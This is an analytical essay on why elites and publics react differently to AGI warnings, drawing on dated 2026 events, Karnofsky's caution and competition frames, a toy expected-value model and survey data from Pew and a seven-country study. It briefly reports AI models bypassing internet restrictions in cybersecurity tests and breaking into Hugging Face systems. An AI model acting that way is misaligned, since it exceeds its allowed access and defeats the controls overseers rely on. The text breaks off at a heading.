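# Why elites hear AGI warnings as opportunity while publics hear danger

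## The September 2026 warnings and five explanations of the split

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every task. Several companies are trying to build both, and some of their leaders and employees say the result could be a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. An AGI warning is a public claim of this kind.

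People who hear such warnings tend to split. Investors, company founders and security officials have often responded by putting more money and effort into AI, reasoning that anything so powerful is worth having or too dangerous to leave to a rival. In polls, most of the public wants development to go more slowly. The people on the first side are usually called elites, a term that covers company leaders, investors, senior officials, legislators and leading researchers, whose positions give them unusual influence over AI. Elites often disagree with one another, so it matters which of them one means. September 2026 is a useful starting point because all of these groups heard much the same warning within about a week.

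### From 8 to 16 September

The warnings followed a summer of AI security incidents. In July, OpenAI's models bypassed internet restrictions during cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, reported similar incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

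On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake, and said that researchers inside see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

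The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, he also considered the risk from current systems low, so his estimate mostly concerns systems that nobody has built.

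On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies to improve AI's capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) noted that more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government by then.

The responses came within days. On 13 September, President Donald Trump attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces" and told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). On 14 September, US share prices fell, with the S&P 500 down 0.48%, though Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) also lists higher oil prices and rising bond yields as causes. By 16 September, pollsters had found that about two-thirds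 of American respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

The president and the public roughly fit the usual description of the split, but the company leaders did not. Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis have about as much riding on AI as anyone alive, yet they were asking for a slowdown. How much weight their words deserve is disputed. David Sacks, a Trump ally, urged executives to stop presenting the proposal as "purely altruistic", and the Associated Press noted a long-standing suspicion that companies talk up the dangers to make their products seem all-powerful. However, Garfinkle (2026) reported in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* that Altman said OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because of safety concerns. A company gives something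 up by delaying a share sale, but it can have several reasons for doing so, and safety is the most flattering one to cite.

### What hearing danger can mean

"Hearing danger" can mean three different attitudes. The first is expecting a catastrophe, or at least thinking one likely enough that a sensible person would not ignore it. The second is pessimism, which means expecting AI to do more harm than good, with or without a catastrophe. The third is wanting a slowdown, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of AI capabilities.

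Polls from the weeks after the warnings cover catastrophe, pessimism and pace, and their headlines are easy to confuse. The poll of 16 September is about catastrophe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers both catastrophe and pessimism. It found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival and, separately, more people expecting harm than good from AI in their daily lives. The AP-NORC poll in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) is about pace, with 64% choosing "too fast". The 73% who are concerned do not necessarily expect extinction, since a person can worry about a house fire, and buy insurance against one, while thinking it very unlikely.

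A person can expect a catastrophe, or take the chance of one seriously, without wanting a slowdown. Amodei held this position for years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that he had long written about the risk of losing control of AI systems, and he still says the idea of pausing "made little sense" when people first proposed it in 2023. Hubinger's case is less clear. He puts the chance of the worst outcome above one in ten and has agreed with a man who quit his job, but he has stayed in his own. Stanciuc reads the two men as accepting the same facts, with Hubinger finding the case for carrying on good enough to keep working.

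People can also want a slowdown without expecting any catastrophe. Superville and Tang describe Americans of both parties alarmed about farmland, water supplies and electricity bills as companies build data centres near small towns, concerns that don't depend on any view about superintelligence. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a public that wants AI slowed but not stopped, and is hopeful about what it will do for science but worried about jobs.

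Pessimism about AI is also distinct from fear of catastrophe. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years but also thinks it could do catastrophic damage, so whether his outlook counts as hopeful depends on how one weighs the two. Someone who expects lost jobs and much more fraud may never have thought about extinction. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, summarised his university's poll by saying that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

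Observers usually judge elites by what they do (fund a company, sign an order, train the next model) and publics by what they tell pollsters. Buying shares doesn't show whether an investor expects a catastrophe. A citizen who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast gives up nothing by saying so, and may use a chatbot every day. Some of the apparent split could therefore come from comparing actions with opinions, and it would shrink if pollsters asked both groups the same question.

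### Two claims in one warning

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who has written at length about AI risk, described the mechanism behind the split well before the September warnings. His Cold Takes essay *How to make the best of the most important century?* describes two ways of looking at very capable AI. In the caution frame, the main danger is that developers build it too fast or too recklessly and everyone loses. In the competition frame, the main concern is which country or company gets there first, since whoever does will make many of the decisions that follow. People who hold the caution frame tend to favour trust between governments, safety standards and less money for AI research, while those who hold the competition frame tend to favour speed and a harder line with foreign rivals. Each side often regards the other's programme as harmful.

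Karnofsky later told a short story about how a warning goes wrong. Someone wants to convince a friend that building AI carelessly is dangerous. The friend won't care about the danger without first believing that AI will be very powerful, so the speaker starts there. The friend absorbs the idea that AI will be powerful, which is easier to grasp, but not the idea that it is dangerous. The friend leaves believing that AI is tremendously important and determined to make sure the right people build it first.

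Coxon's posts have the same construction. In one of them, as Garfinkle quotes it, he tells readers not to underestimate the technology and predicts "superhuman systems that can hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight". The next thread opens by claiming that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. The first passage alone reads much like an investment pitch. The News International's *Why AI researchers are suddenly warning about humanity's future* (2026) argues that a technology strong enough to endanger mankind should also be strong enough to attract astronomical valuations.

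Why should the power claim travel better? Karnofsky gives several reasons, and he thinks none of them a good one:

- People get more excited about good guys beating bad guys than about everyone avoiding an impersonal disaster.
- They are too sure who the good guys are.
- The competition frame recommends things that are lucrative and energising, such as speeding up a favoured company.
- Misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) is abstract and sounds like science fiction, whereas falling behind a frightening country is easy to picture.

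He was especially worried about governments, and most of all about national security circles, because he thinks their culture focuses more on staying ahead of other countries than on dangers that all countries share.

The word "dangerous" is also ambiguous. Governments want missiles partly because they are dangerous to someone else, whereas misaligned AI would be dangerous to its owner. A listener who hears "AI is dangerous" and thinks of a missile will still want to hurry. Karnofsky therefore recommends that people who spread warnings explain how AI could turn against the people who build it, which gives those builders a reason to go slowly. He rejects the argument that warnings have so far done more harm than good by drawing investment into AI.

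By September 2026 the danger claim had become easier to grasp than it was when Karnofsky wrote. Garfinkle quotes Emily Forlini, a colleague at *Fortune*, who thought Coxon reached people whom earlier warnings had missed because the Hugging Face break-in had supplied a tangible case of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, and because the public was already uneasy about data centres and jobs. If she is right, abstraction had helped hold the danger claim back, as Karnofsky supposed. This is hard to check, because Coxon also gave a round of media interviews on the day he posted, and the singer Sheryl Crow told her followers to take him seriously. His reach may owe as much to that publicity as to the break-in.

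The frames do not map neatly onto policies. Karnofsky says a person in the caution frame could want haste, so that one careful country gains a lead large enough to give it time to work on safety. Amodei's September proposal partly follows this reasoning. He asked for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China so that American companies could slow down and still be ahead. Trump's reply fits the frames more neatly, since he accepted that the technology is powerful and said the critics were raising "things that won't happen".

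Karnofsky's account explains how one message can produce two reactions, but not which people will have which reaction. If the power claim is simply easier to absorb, everyone should absorb it first and want to race. The public has at least as much reason as investors to find misaligned AI abstract, yet it is more cautious. Something about the hearers must affect either which claim they absorb or what they do once they have absorbed both.

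Jedlička (2026) makes a sociological version of this argument in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of forecasts that treat society as a passive recipient of AI. He argues that people respond to a new technology according to how they interpret it and weigh its costs and benefits in their own situations, and that the objective facts matter less. He gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who believe that a sound bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. The competition frame can work in the same way, because a government that believes its rival is racing will race, which gives the rival a reason to race too. Jedlička's paper is theoretical, and he does not measure which features of a person's situation matter most. These features include income, job, information and temperament, and the five explanations try to identify which of them matter most.

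### Five explanations and what each predicts

The most familiar explanation is that elites have money at stake. A stake is what a person already holds (money, shares, pay or status) that rises or falls with AI development. If stakes drive the split, elites press on because they would lose something they have now in a slowdown, and equally senior people without such holdings should sound more like the public. Some holdings may gain from a slowdown, so the prediction depends on which shares a person owns. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that on 14 September shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by more than 3% while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose, since companies that spend heavily on AI might profit by spending less.

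The professional role explanation attributes the split to duty. An official whose job is to keep the country ahead of its rivals, or a chief executive who answers to a board, has a reason to press on that is unrelated to private wealth and ends with the job. Karnofsky's remarks about security officials fit this explanation. If it is right, a national security adviser who owns no shares should still hear a warning as a reason to hurry, and might hear it differently a year after leaving office.

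Confidence in their own control could explain why founders hear opportunity. A founder may believe that carelessly built AI would be a disaster but that their own team would build it carefully. Amodei describes Anthropic's original purpose as a "middle way" between leaving the technology to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly, which would show that a company could be careful and still succeed. If this explanation is right, the people who run the work should be calmer than those who only fund or regulate it, especially about their own project, and evidence that control has failed should change their minds. Amodei cites the Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons for changing his, and he warns his peers against dismissing it as one company's failure.

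The explanation from technical knowledge is that the public fears AI because it does not understand it. If so, insiders should be calmer than outsiders, and better-informed outsiders should be calmer than the rest. The September warnings fit poorly with this explanation, since Coxon trained models for a living and Hubinger leads research on the very hazard in question. The explanation could be revised to say that knowledge moves people in either direction, but then it would no longer explain why elites and publics differ in the way they do. Still, these are only two researchers, and people who raise an alarm are more likely to make the news.

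The remaining explanation is that the public may see a smaller prize, meaning the future gain a person expects if AI development succeeds. Founders and investors can picture their gains. To a bus driver or a teacher, the gains may seem remote or likely to go to someone else, while the risk of dying in a catastrophe is shared equally. Wanting a slowdown would then be a sensible response to a bad bargain that doesn't require ignorance or panic. If so, members of the public who do expect to gain should sound more like investors, and elites who expect nothing should sound more like the public.

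| Explanation | Differences within elites | Differences within publics | People who change position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | Owners of AI shares and people on AI pay press on; equally senior people without them are warier | People whose savings or wages rise with AI favour going on; people whose jobs it threatens do not | They move after buying, selling, joining or leaving |
| Role | Those with a rival to beat press on, whatever they own | Little difference, since few people hold such posts | They move on taking up or leaving a post |
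| Confidence in own control | Those who run the work press on, but distrust others who do the same | People who feel able to steer the AI they use are calmer | They move after control visibly fails |
| Technical knowledge | Researchers are calmer than investors and officials | The better informed are calmer | They grow calmer as they learn more |
| Distance from the prize | Those who expect little for themselves answer as the public does | Those who expect a gain favour going on | They move as the gain comes nearer or recedes |

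The last column is the most informative because when a person changes position, their age, sex, schooling and upbringing stay fixed. A gap between elites and publics, however, could be a composition effect. Company leaders and investors are disproportionately male, rich and highly educated, and if rich, educated men in general worry less about AI, that could explain the gap without any effect of elite position. Anyone who attributes a gap between groups to one of the five explanations has to rule this out first.

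People who changed their minds are still hard to interpret, because the order of events matters. Coxon changed his mind and lost his AI salary at about the same time. By his own account the conviction came first and led him to give up the job, which doesn't fit the explanation a believer in stakes might offer, that he was free to speak once the salary stopped. The News International presents the hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones as another convert. In May he predicted that AI would keep growing for two more years, and by September he was comparing the situation to waiting for a Category 6 hurricane. But he may not have changed his mind, because the May prediction was about growth and the September remark was about danger. An investor can believe both, as we would expect under the two-claim account.

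### A worked example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how the five explanations differ and where they overlap. All the numbers are made up for illustration, and nobody has measured anything like them.

Suppose that a person compares two courses, going on with AI development and holding back. Let p be the chance that going on ends in catastrophe, d the harm the catastrophe would do, and b the person's gain if all goes well. Going on is then worth (1−p)b − pd on average. Let r be the loss from holding back while a rival continues, so that holding back is worth −r. The person favours going on when the former exceeds the latter, which rearranges to

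(1−p)b + r > pd.

In this example, d is 100 for everyone, and a citizen, an investor, an official and a founder all hear the same warning, with p at 0.1. The citizen gains little from AI (b = 2) and has no rival to fear. The investor gains a great deal (b = 50). The official gains no more than the citizen but must answer for falling behind (r = 15). The founder gains a modest amount (b = 5). In a further row, the founder believes that his or her own control cuts the risk to 0.02. The last row is for an insider who gains as little as the citizen and whose technical knowledge leads them to put p at 0.01.

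| Person | p | b | r | (1−p)b + r | pd | Favours | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | 0.10 | 2 | 0 | 1.8 | 10 | stopping | 2.0% |
| Investor | 0.10 | 50 | 0 | 45 | 10 | going on | 33.3% |
| Official | 0.10 | 2 | 15 | 16.8 | 10 | going on | 16.7% |
| Founder | 0.10 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 10 | stopping | 4.8% |
| Founder, trusting own control | 0.02 | 5 | 0 | 4.9 | 2 | going on | 4.8% |
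| Insider | 0.01 | 2 | 0 | 1.98 | 1 | going on | 2.0% |

The right-hand column gives the probability of catastrophe at which each person would change sides. Solving the inequality for p gives p < (b + r)/(b + d), so the citizen wants to stop if p is above about 2%, while the investor wants to continue until p reaches one in three. A figure like Hubinger's 10% falls between these thresholds, so the two could accept his estimate, agree about every other fact and still disagree about whether to stop.

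The example also puts Karnofsky's story into numbers. Someone who had not thought much about AI might have b = 5, r = 5 and p = 0.02 after a conversation in which they took in only the power claim. The left side is then 9.9 and the right side is 2, so they want to go on. If they had also taken in the danger claim, and it had raised p to 0.1, the left side would be 9.5 and the right side 10, and they would want to stop, though only just. In both cases the warning raised what they thought there was to win and to lose, so the different outcomes are due entirely to p.

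One simplification in the rule is that it treats holding back as perfectly safe, which makes little sense if a rival is still building. Suppose the rival would bring about the catastrophe anyway with probability 0.09. Holding back then carries an expected harm of 9. The citizen, with no more to gain than before, compares 1.8 + 9 = 10.8 for holding back with 10 for going on, and favours going on. Coxon attributes this reasoning to his former colleagues. It also explains why somebody could refuse to stop alone and sincerely support a general slowdown. If the rival stops too, the rival's risk and the official's r disappear, and the official faces the citizen's original comparison of 1.8 with 10. That official might answer no to a pollster who asked "should we slow down?" and yes to "should everyone slow down together?"

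The other simplification is the size of d. At 100, a catastrophe is only twice as bad as the investor's gain is good, which is a strange way to value human extinction. If d alone rises to 1,000, stopping becomes the better choice in all six rows, including the investor's (45 against 100) and the insider's (1.98 against 10). The disagreement in the table therefore depends on the harm being fairly close in size to the gains. Elites who consider extinction enormously bad and still press on must believe that p is tiny or that somebody else would cause the disaster anyway.

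Each explanation affects a particular term. Role affects r. Control and knowledge both affect p, but asking how risky the same work would be if a competitor did it can distinguish them. The founder who trusts his or her own control puts the risk at 0.02 for the home team and nearer 0.1 for the competitor, while the insider puts it at 0.01 for both.

Stake and prize are harder to separate, since both enter through b. Investors usually have both, because AI has already enriched their portfolios and they expect more. Learning which one matters requires people who have only one. A retired teacher whose pension fund holds a lot of Nvidia has a stake but may expect no prize. A patient whose illness AI might help cure has a prize without a stake. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a gain of that kind would matter to someone who had never owned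 a share. If pension savers and patients both lean towards continuing AI development, then b matters in general. If only one group does, that is evidence for the explanation that fits that group over the other.

The probability p is also a problem, because it has no established value. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that lay people and journalists who hear "10%" from a company's head of alignment science take it for an expert estimate, although no one has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. The objection is fair about where the number comes from, but it does not show that the number is too high, and a person who rejects it still has to act on some p. Specialists have not agreed on a value. Karnofsky cites an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which some put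 the chance that the alignment problem would drastically worsen the future below 5% and others put it above 95%. Two equally informed people can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the rule without either making a mistake.

The same leeway lets b influence p. Suppose a fair reading of the evidence would put the investor's p at 0.4. The left side is then 30 and the right side 40, so the investor ought to want to stop. But an investor with a portfolio to protect may find the reassuring arguments more persuasive than they are, settle on 0.1, and continue with a clear conscience. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. In a survey, this investor would look like anyone else with a low estimate of the risk, and the researcher would attribute to knowledge or confidence an effect caused by money. Asking the investor to explain the estimate would not reveal the bias, because the investor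 believes the explanation. Researchers would have to compare investors with people who know as much but have no investment, or survey the same person before and after their holdings changed while the evidence stayed the same.

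## Pew's survey of AI experts and the public

The split may come partly from comparing what elites do with what publics tell pollsters. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead compares answers to the same questions from 5,410 U.S. adults and 1,013 people who work on AI. Pew carried out the surveys between August and October 2024, about two years before the September 2026 warnings, and published the comparison in April 2025. It did not ask about extinction or the pace of development, which other surveys of AI researchers and the polls of autumn 2026 cover. It did record who the respondents were and where the experts worked, so readers can check several of the five explanations against each other.

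### Who the experts were

The 5,410 adults belong to a standing panel that Pew recruits by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. Pew weights their answers so that the panel matches the national population on age, sex, education, party and other traits.

No complete list of AI experts exists, so Pew Research Center built its own from people who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. Some were academic meetings such as NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, and others were trade events or conferences on ethics and fairness. Pew included only people living in the United States, to make the expert and public surveys easier to compare, and wanted enough women to compare men's and women's answers. The list had 8,377 names, and Pew found email addresses for 7,933 of them. The first invitations drew very few replies, so Pew waited for the academic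 year to start and then offered a $25 gift card. About 12% answered. Pew could not weight the answers because no one knows the make-up of the whole profession, and it warns that they represent only the people who replied.

Most of the experts Pew surveyed are not elites in any strong sense. Two-thirds worked at a college or university, 21% at a private company and 2% in government. Four in ten were students. A doctoral student with a paper at NeurIPS counts as an expert, while an investor with a billion dollars in AI companies counts only if they work on AI and spoke at one of the conferences. The study can show how people who know AI well and earn their living from it differ from everyone else. It can't test the role explanation, because it included only about 20 government employees, too few to analyse.

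Only 12% of the experts on the list replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. This may well distort the size of the gap between experts and the public, but it is unlikely to have created it. Of those who replied, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 17% of the public. For the share among all the experts on the list to be 17%, only about 12% of those who didn't reply could have expected a positive effect. They would have to be gloomier about AI than the average American, which is hard to believe of people who chose to work on it.

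### What the two groups disagree about

The figures below are percentages of each group. Most of the questions concern the next 20 years.

| View | Experts | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 74 | 17 | 57 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76 | 24 | 52 |
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73 | 23 | 50 |
| Positive effect on the economy | 69 | 21 | 48 |
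| Positive effect on medical care | 84 | 44 | 40 |
| Positive effect on the United States | 56 | 17 | 39 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39 | 64 | 25 |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55 | 59 | 4 |
| More worried that government regulation will be too weak than too strong | 56 | 58 | 2 |

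The widest gaps between experts and the public are all about gains. The two groups are much closer on harm and give almost the same answers on regulation. In the terms of the worked example, they seem to differ a good deal over b, the gain a person expects, and less over p, the chance that things go badly. The comparison is rough because the questions use different scales and "major harm" may mean anything from mass fraud to extinction. Still, the pattern is roughly what we would expect if the public is cautious because it stands to gain less.

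A third of the public was unsure whether AI would help or harm them personally, compared with 9% of the experts. This difference seems to explain only a small part of the gap between the two groups. Among those who weren't unsure, 84% of the experts and 36% of the public expected to benefit, which narrows the gap from 52 points to 48.

The answers about jobs don't divide as clearly into optimism and pessimism. Experts were less worried about employment overall, with only 25% extremely or very concerned about job losses, compared with 56% of the public. Yet 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, and 38% expected fewer jobs for lawyers, compared with 23%. This is probably because experts rate AI's abilities more highly. About half of them thought AI already drove people around better than professional drivers do, compared with 19% of the public.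 Experts' knowledge seems to have raised their estimate of what AI can do, leading them to expect greater gains but also some greater losses.

Few of those losses would fall on the experts themselves, who don't work in jobs like truck driving. Software engineering is closer to their own work, and half of the experts who answered that question expected it to shrink. Three-quarters of the whole sample still expected to benefit overall. Either they thought that other engineers would lose their jobs, or they valued other benefits more. Many experts were already benefiting from AI. Nearly all of them had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public, and among people who had used one, 61% of experts but only 33% of the public found it extremely or very helpful.

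Agreement on regulation may hide differences in what people want. Somebody who wants light rules but expects Congress to pass none can say that regulation will not go far enough, and so can somebody who wants a ban. People can also want regulation without wanting a slowdown. One of the 30 experts Pew interviewed at length, a nonprofit employee, combined the competition and caution frames, fearing that too much regulation would leave America behind but adding that "for us not to have guardrails around [AI], to me, is wild". Even so, 56% of experts said regulation would not go far enough, a striking share for a group with so much to gain from AI. If experts heard only opportunity in AI, we would expect most of them to worry about too many rules, but only 28% did.

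The survey offers little evidence that elites are more hopeful about AI because they feel in control of it. Pew asked how much control people had over whether AI was used in their own lives, and 59% of the public and 46% of experts answered not too much or none. More than half of each group wanted more control. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that this lack of choice sets AI apart from the early internet, which people used because they wanted to. That could explain some of the public's unease, but the experts had nearly the same complaint and were hopeful anyway. Pew did not ask about founders' confidence in their own teams, which is a separate matter.

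All of these answers are now old. Yam was still using the 2024 expert figures in that conversation, and so does Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, the university's annual compilation of data on AI. The chapter's online summary gives the 73% against 23% for jobs, and the matching figures for the economy and medicine, without a date and beside results from 2025, so a reader could easily take them for current opinion. The summary also reports that in 2025, 41% of Americans thought federal regulation would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and more than a third were unsure. Among those who took a side, 60% chose "not far enough", down from 73% in Pew's 2024 survey, though different samples and wording could produce a fall of that size. The experts surveyed in 2024 had not seen AI agents break into Hugging Face, and we can't know from their answers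 whether they would be as hopeful now.

### Differences among the experts

Experts as a group know more about AI than the public, have more to gain from it and have more invested in it, so comparing the two groups can't show which of these differences explains their views. Comparing experts with one another is more useful for this, because all of them know the field.

| View (% of experts) | Men | Women | University | Company |
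|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive effect on the United States | 63 | 36 | 55 | 63 |
| More excited than concerned | 53 | 30 | 45 | 54 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 81 | 64 | 75 | 80 |
| Want more control over AI in my life | 54 | 67 | 61 | 50 |

Company employees were only a little more hopeful than academics. If money at stake were the main cause, they should have been much more hopeful. The difference on national impact was eight points, and with about 670 university respondents and 210 from companies, chance alone could produce a difference of about seven. The small difference is only weak evidence against the stake explanation, because academics also have grants, reputations and, for students, the industry salaries they may soon earn at stake.

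The gap was much wider on trust. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, against 39% of those who worked for companies. An explanation based on confidence in control fits best here, since the people closest to the work trust it more. But company employees may also be reluctant to think badly of whoever pays them. Or researchers who distrust companies may prefer to stay at universities, which could produce the gap without anyone changing their mind. Only a survey that followed the same people from a university to a company could settle the matter. General trustfulness doesn't seem to be the cause, since company employees were only slightly less sceptical of the government than academics were (48% against 56%), and Pew Research Center treats that as no real difference. Still, 39% is a large share of company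 employees to doubt their own industry.

Experts' views differed far more by sex than by employer. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country, a gap of 27 points. Among the public, 22% of men and 12% of women did, a gap of 10 points. Men and women who publish on AI thus disagreed more than men and women in general, the opposite of what we should see if fear of AI came mainly from not understanding it.

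Having less to gain from AI might explain part of this. Female experts were less likely than male experts to expect personal benefit, and 27% of them thought that the people who design AI take women's views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 50% of the men. But the women may also work on different problems from the men. If more of them came from the conferences on fairness and ethics, for example, their pessimism could reflect what they study. In that case, their technical knowledge would be making them more worried.

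### How much of the gap is composition

Men were more hopeful about AI than women, and 74% of the experts were men. The experts could therefore look more hopeful than the public because of their gender mix, even if working on AI had changed nobody's mind.

Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, has shown that this is a common mistake. He pooled experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and compared decades of foreign policy surveys that covered both groups. In the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), he concludes that political scientists overstate how differently elites make decisions. He also argues that many gaps in attitudes come from "basic compositional differences" rather than from what elites know about the subject. The blogger went further and inferred that elites argue from the biases of their class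 and demographic group, which makes their expertise less valuable than it looks.

Kertzer's evidence comes mostly from foreign policy, so it gives us reason to expect a composition effect in AI but no estimate of its size. Pew's figures by sex allow a rough one. Among the 95% of experts who identified as a man or a woman, 78% were men. A public with that mix would have been 0.78 × 22 + 0.22 × 12 ≈ 20% positive about AI's effect on the country, rather than 17%. If we instead weight expert men and women equally, the experts' figure falls from 56% to (63 + 36) ÷ 2 = 49.5%. Here are both corrections for three of the questions, in percentage points.

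| View | Actual gap | Gap if the public had the experts' mix of sexes | Gap if half the experts were women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive effect on the United States | 39 | 36.2 | 32.5 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 52 | 47.9 | 48.5 |
| More excited than concerned | 36 | 33.8 | 30.5 |

Sex therefore accounts for about 6% to 17% of the gap, depending on the question and the method. Most of the gap would remain in a profession with as many women as men. Even among female experts, 36% were positive, compared with 22% of men in the public.

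The white male effect, an older finding from research on risk perception, can't explain much of the gap between the experts and the public. Since the 1990s, researchers have reported that white men in the United States rate a wide range of hazards as less dangerous than women and non-white men do. Some of them suspect that white men see less risk because they control and profit from more of the things in question. But only 32% of Pew's experts were White, and White adults in the public sample were more worried about AI than other groups. Among White adults, 54% were more concerned than excited, against 47% of Black and Hispanic adults and 28% of Asian adults. Men were less concerned than women (46% against 55%), so the sex difference does appear for AI.

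Race accounts for more of the gap than sex does, in a direction that the white male effect would not predict. Half the experts were Asian, and Asian adults were the most hopeful group in the public, with 31% expecting a positive effect on the country compared with 15% of White adults. A public with the experts' racial mix would be about 24% positive, which closes seven of the 39 points. Adding the corrections for race and sex accounts for about a quarter of the gap, but this sum is crude. Pew's figures for Asian adults come from 551 people, who took the survey mainly in English, and some of their optimism may come from their age or education rather than race.

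Pew's appendix breaks down the public's answers by sex, age and race but not by education, the most important trait. Among the experts, 86% had postgraduate education. If Americans with advanced degrees are much more hopeful about AI than other Americans, demographic differences could explain considerably more than a quarter of the gap between the experts and the public.

Elites can also be wrong about what the public thinks. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used seven paired surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites consistently believed that the public was more isolationist than it was. Pew's experts may have made a comparable mistake, since 79% thought that Americans interact with AI at least several times a day, while 27% of adults reported doing so. The experts could be partly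 right, because people don't always notice the AI in a news feed or a bank's fraud checks. But someone who assumes that the public interacts with AI all day may also assume that the public shares in its benefits.

### Prosperous professionals in seven countries

A newer study gives some idea of how schooling and income affect views on AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, and published the results in July 2026. They used a conjoint experiment, a method that infers people's priorities from their choices between packages of features. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation,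 whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. The difference in how often people chose safety proposals and innovation proposals therefore measures how strongly they preferred safety to innovation.

Overall, people chose the safety proposals about 56% of the time and the innovation proposals about 44%, a 12-point gap. Preferences about who should write the rules, and at what level, were about a quarter as strong.

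Lundgren and Tallberg then compared 1,632 elite respondents, who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 non-elite respondents, who had none of these. They left out everyone in between. The safety gap was 8.5 points smaller in the elite group. Elite respondents also preferred government to technology firms by 8.6 points more than non-elite respondents did, and the groups did not differ detectably over national or international rules.

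The shift towards innovation resembles the split in everything but size. But these elites are prosperous professionals who share the schooling and income of company leaders and senior officials without holding their posts, and most of them presumably have no influence over AI. If such people care less about safety than poorer people do, some of the gap between company leaders and the public would exist whoever ran the companies, which is the composition effect Kertzer describes. Their stronger preference for government control is harder to explain by financial interest, since an investor protecting their shares would usually prefer to let the companies set the rules.

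This evidence is weaker than the precise figures suggest. Lundgren and Tallberg preregistered most of their hypotheses, but not this one, and they label the comparison exploratory. The mix of countries in the elite group is also a problem. High incomes were far more common among respondents in India (48%) and China (35%) than in the United States (13%) or Germany (13%), and people in India and China also cared least about safety. Differences between countries could therefore account for some of the 8.5 points. Weighting reduces the imbalance, particularly in India, but Lundgren and Tallberg mention no separate adjustment for country in their description of the test.

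In the same study, respondents who answered three factual questions about AI correctly preferred safety about as strongly as everyone else, although they were more supportive of government control. This counts against the idea that the public is cautious out of ignorance, at least for the basic knowledge that a quiz can measure. In all three areas, people who thought AI would affect them badly preferred safety more strongly than people who expected it to affect them well, as Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted before they collected the data. We would expect this if people are cautious because they stand to gain little from AI, but people who dread AI for any other reason would answer the same way.

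## AI researchers and the effect of technical knowledge

Pew's experts were less likely than the public to expect major harm from AI, as we would expect if technical knowledge made people less worried. But technical knowledge is only one kind of knowledge about AI. An engineer may know how a language model works without having read any argument that it could escape human control, and a student may use a chatbot for every essay without knowing about either subject. The evidence suggests that these kinds of knowledge have different effects on how dangerous people think AI is.

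### Experts and the public before AI

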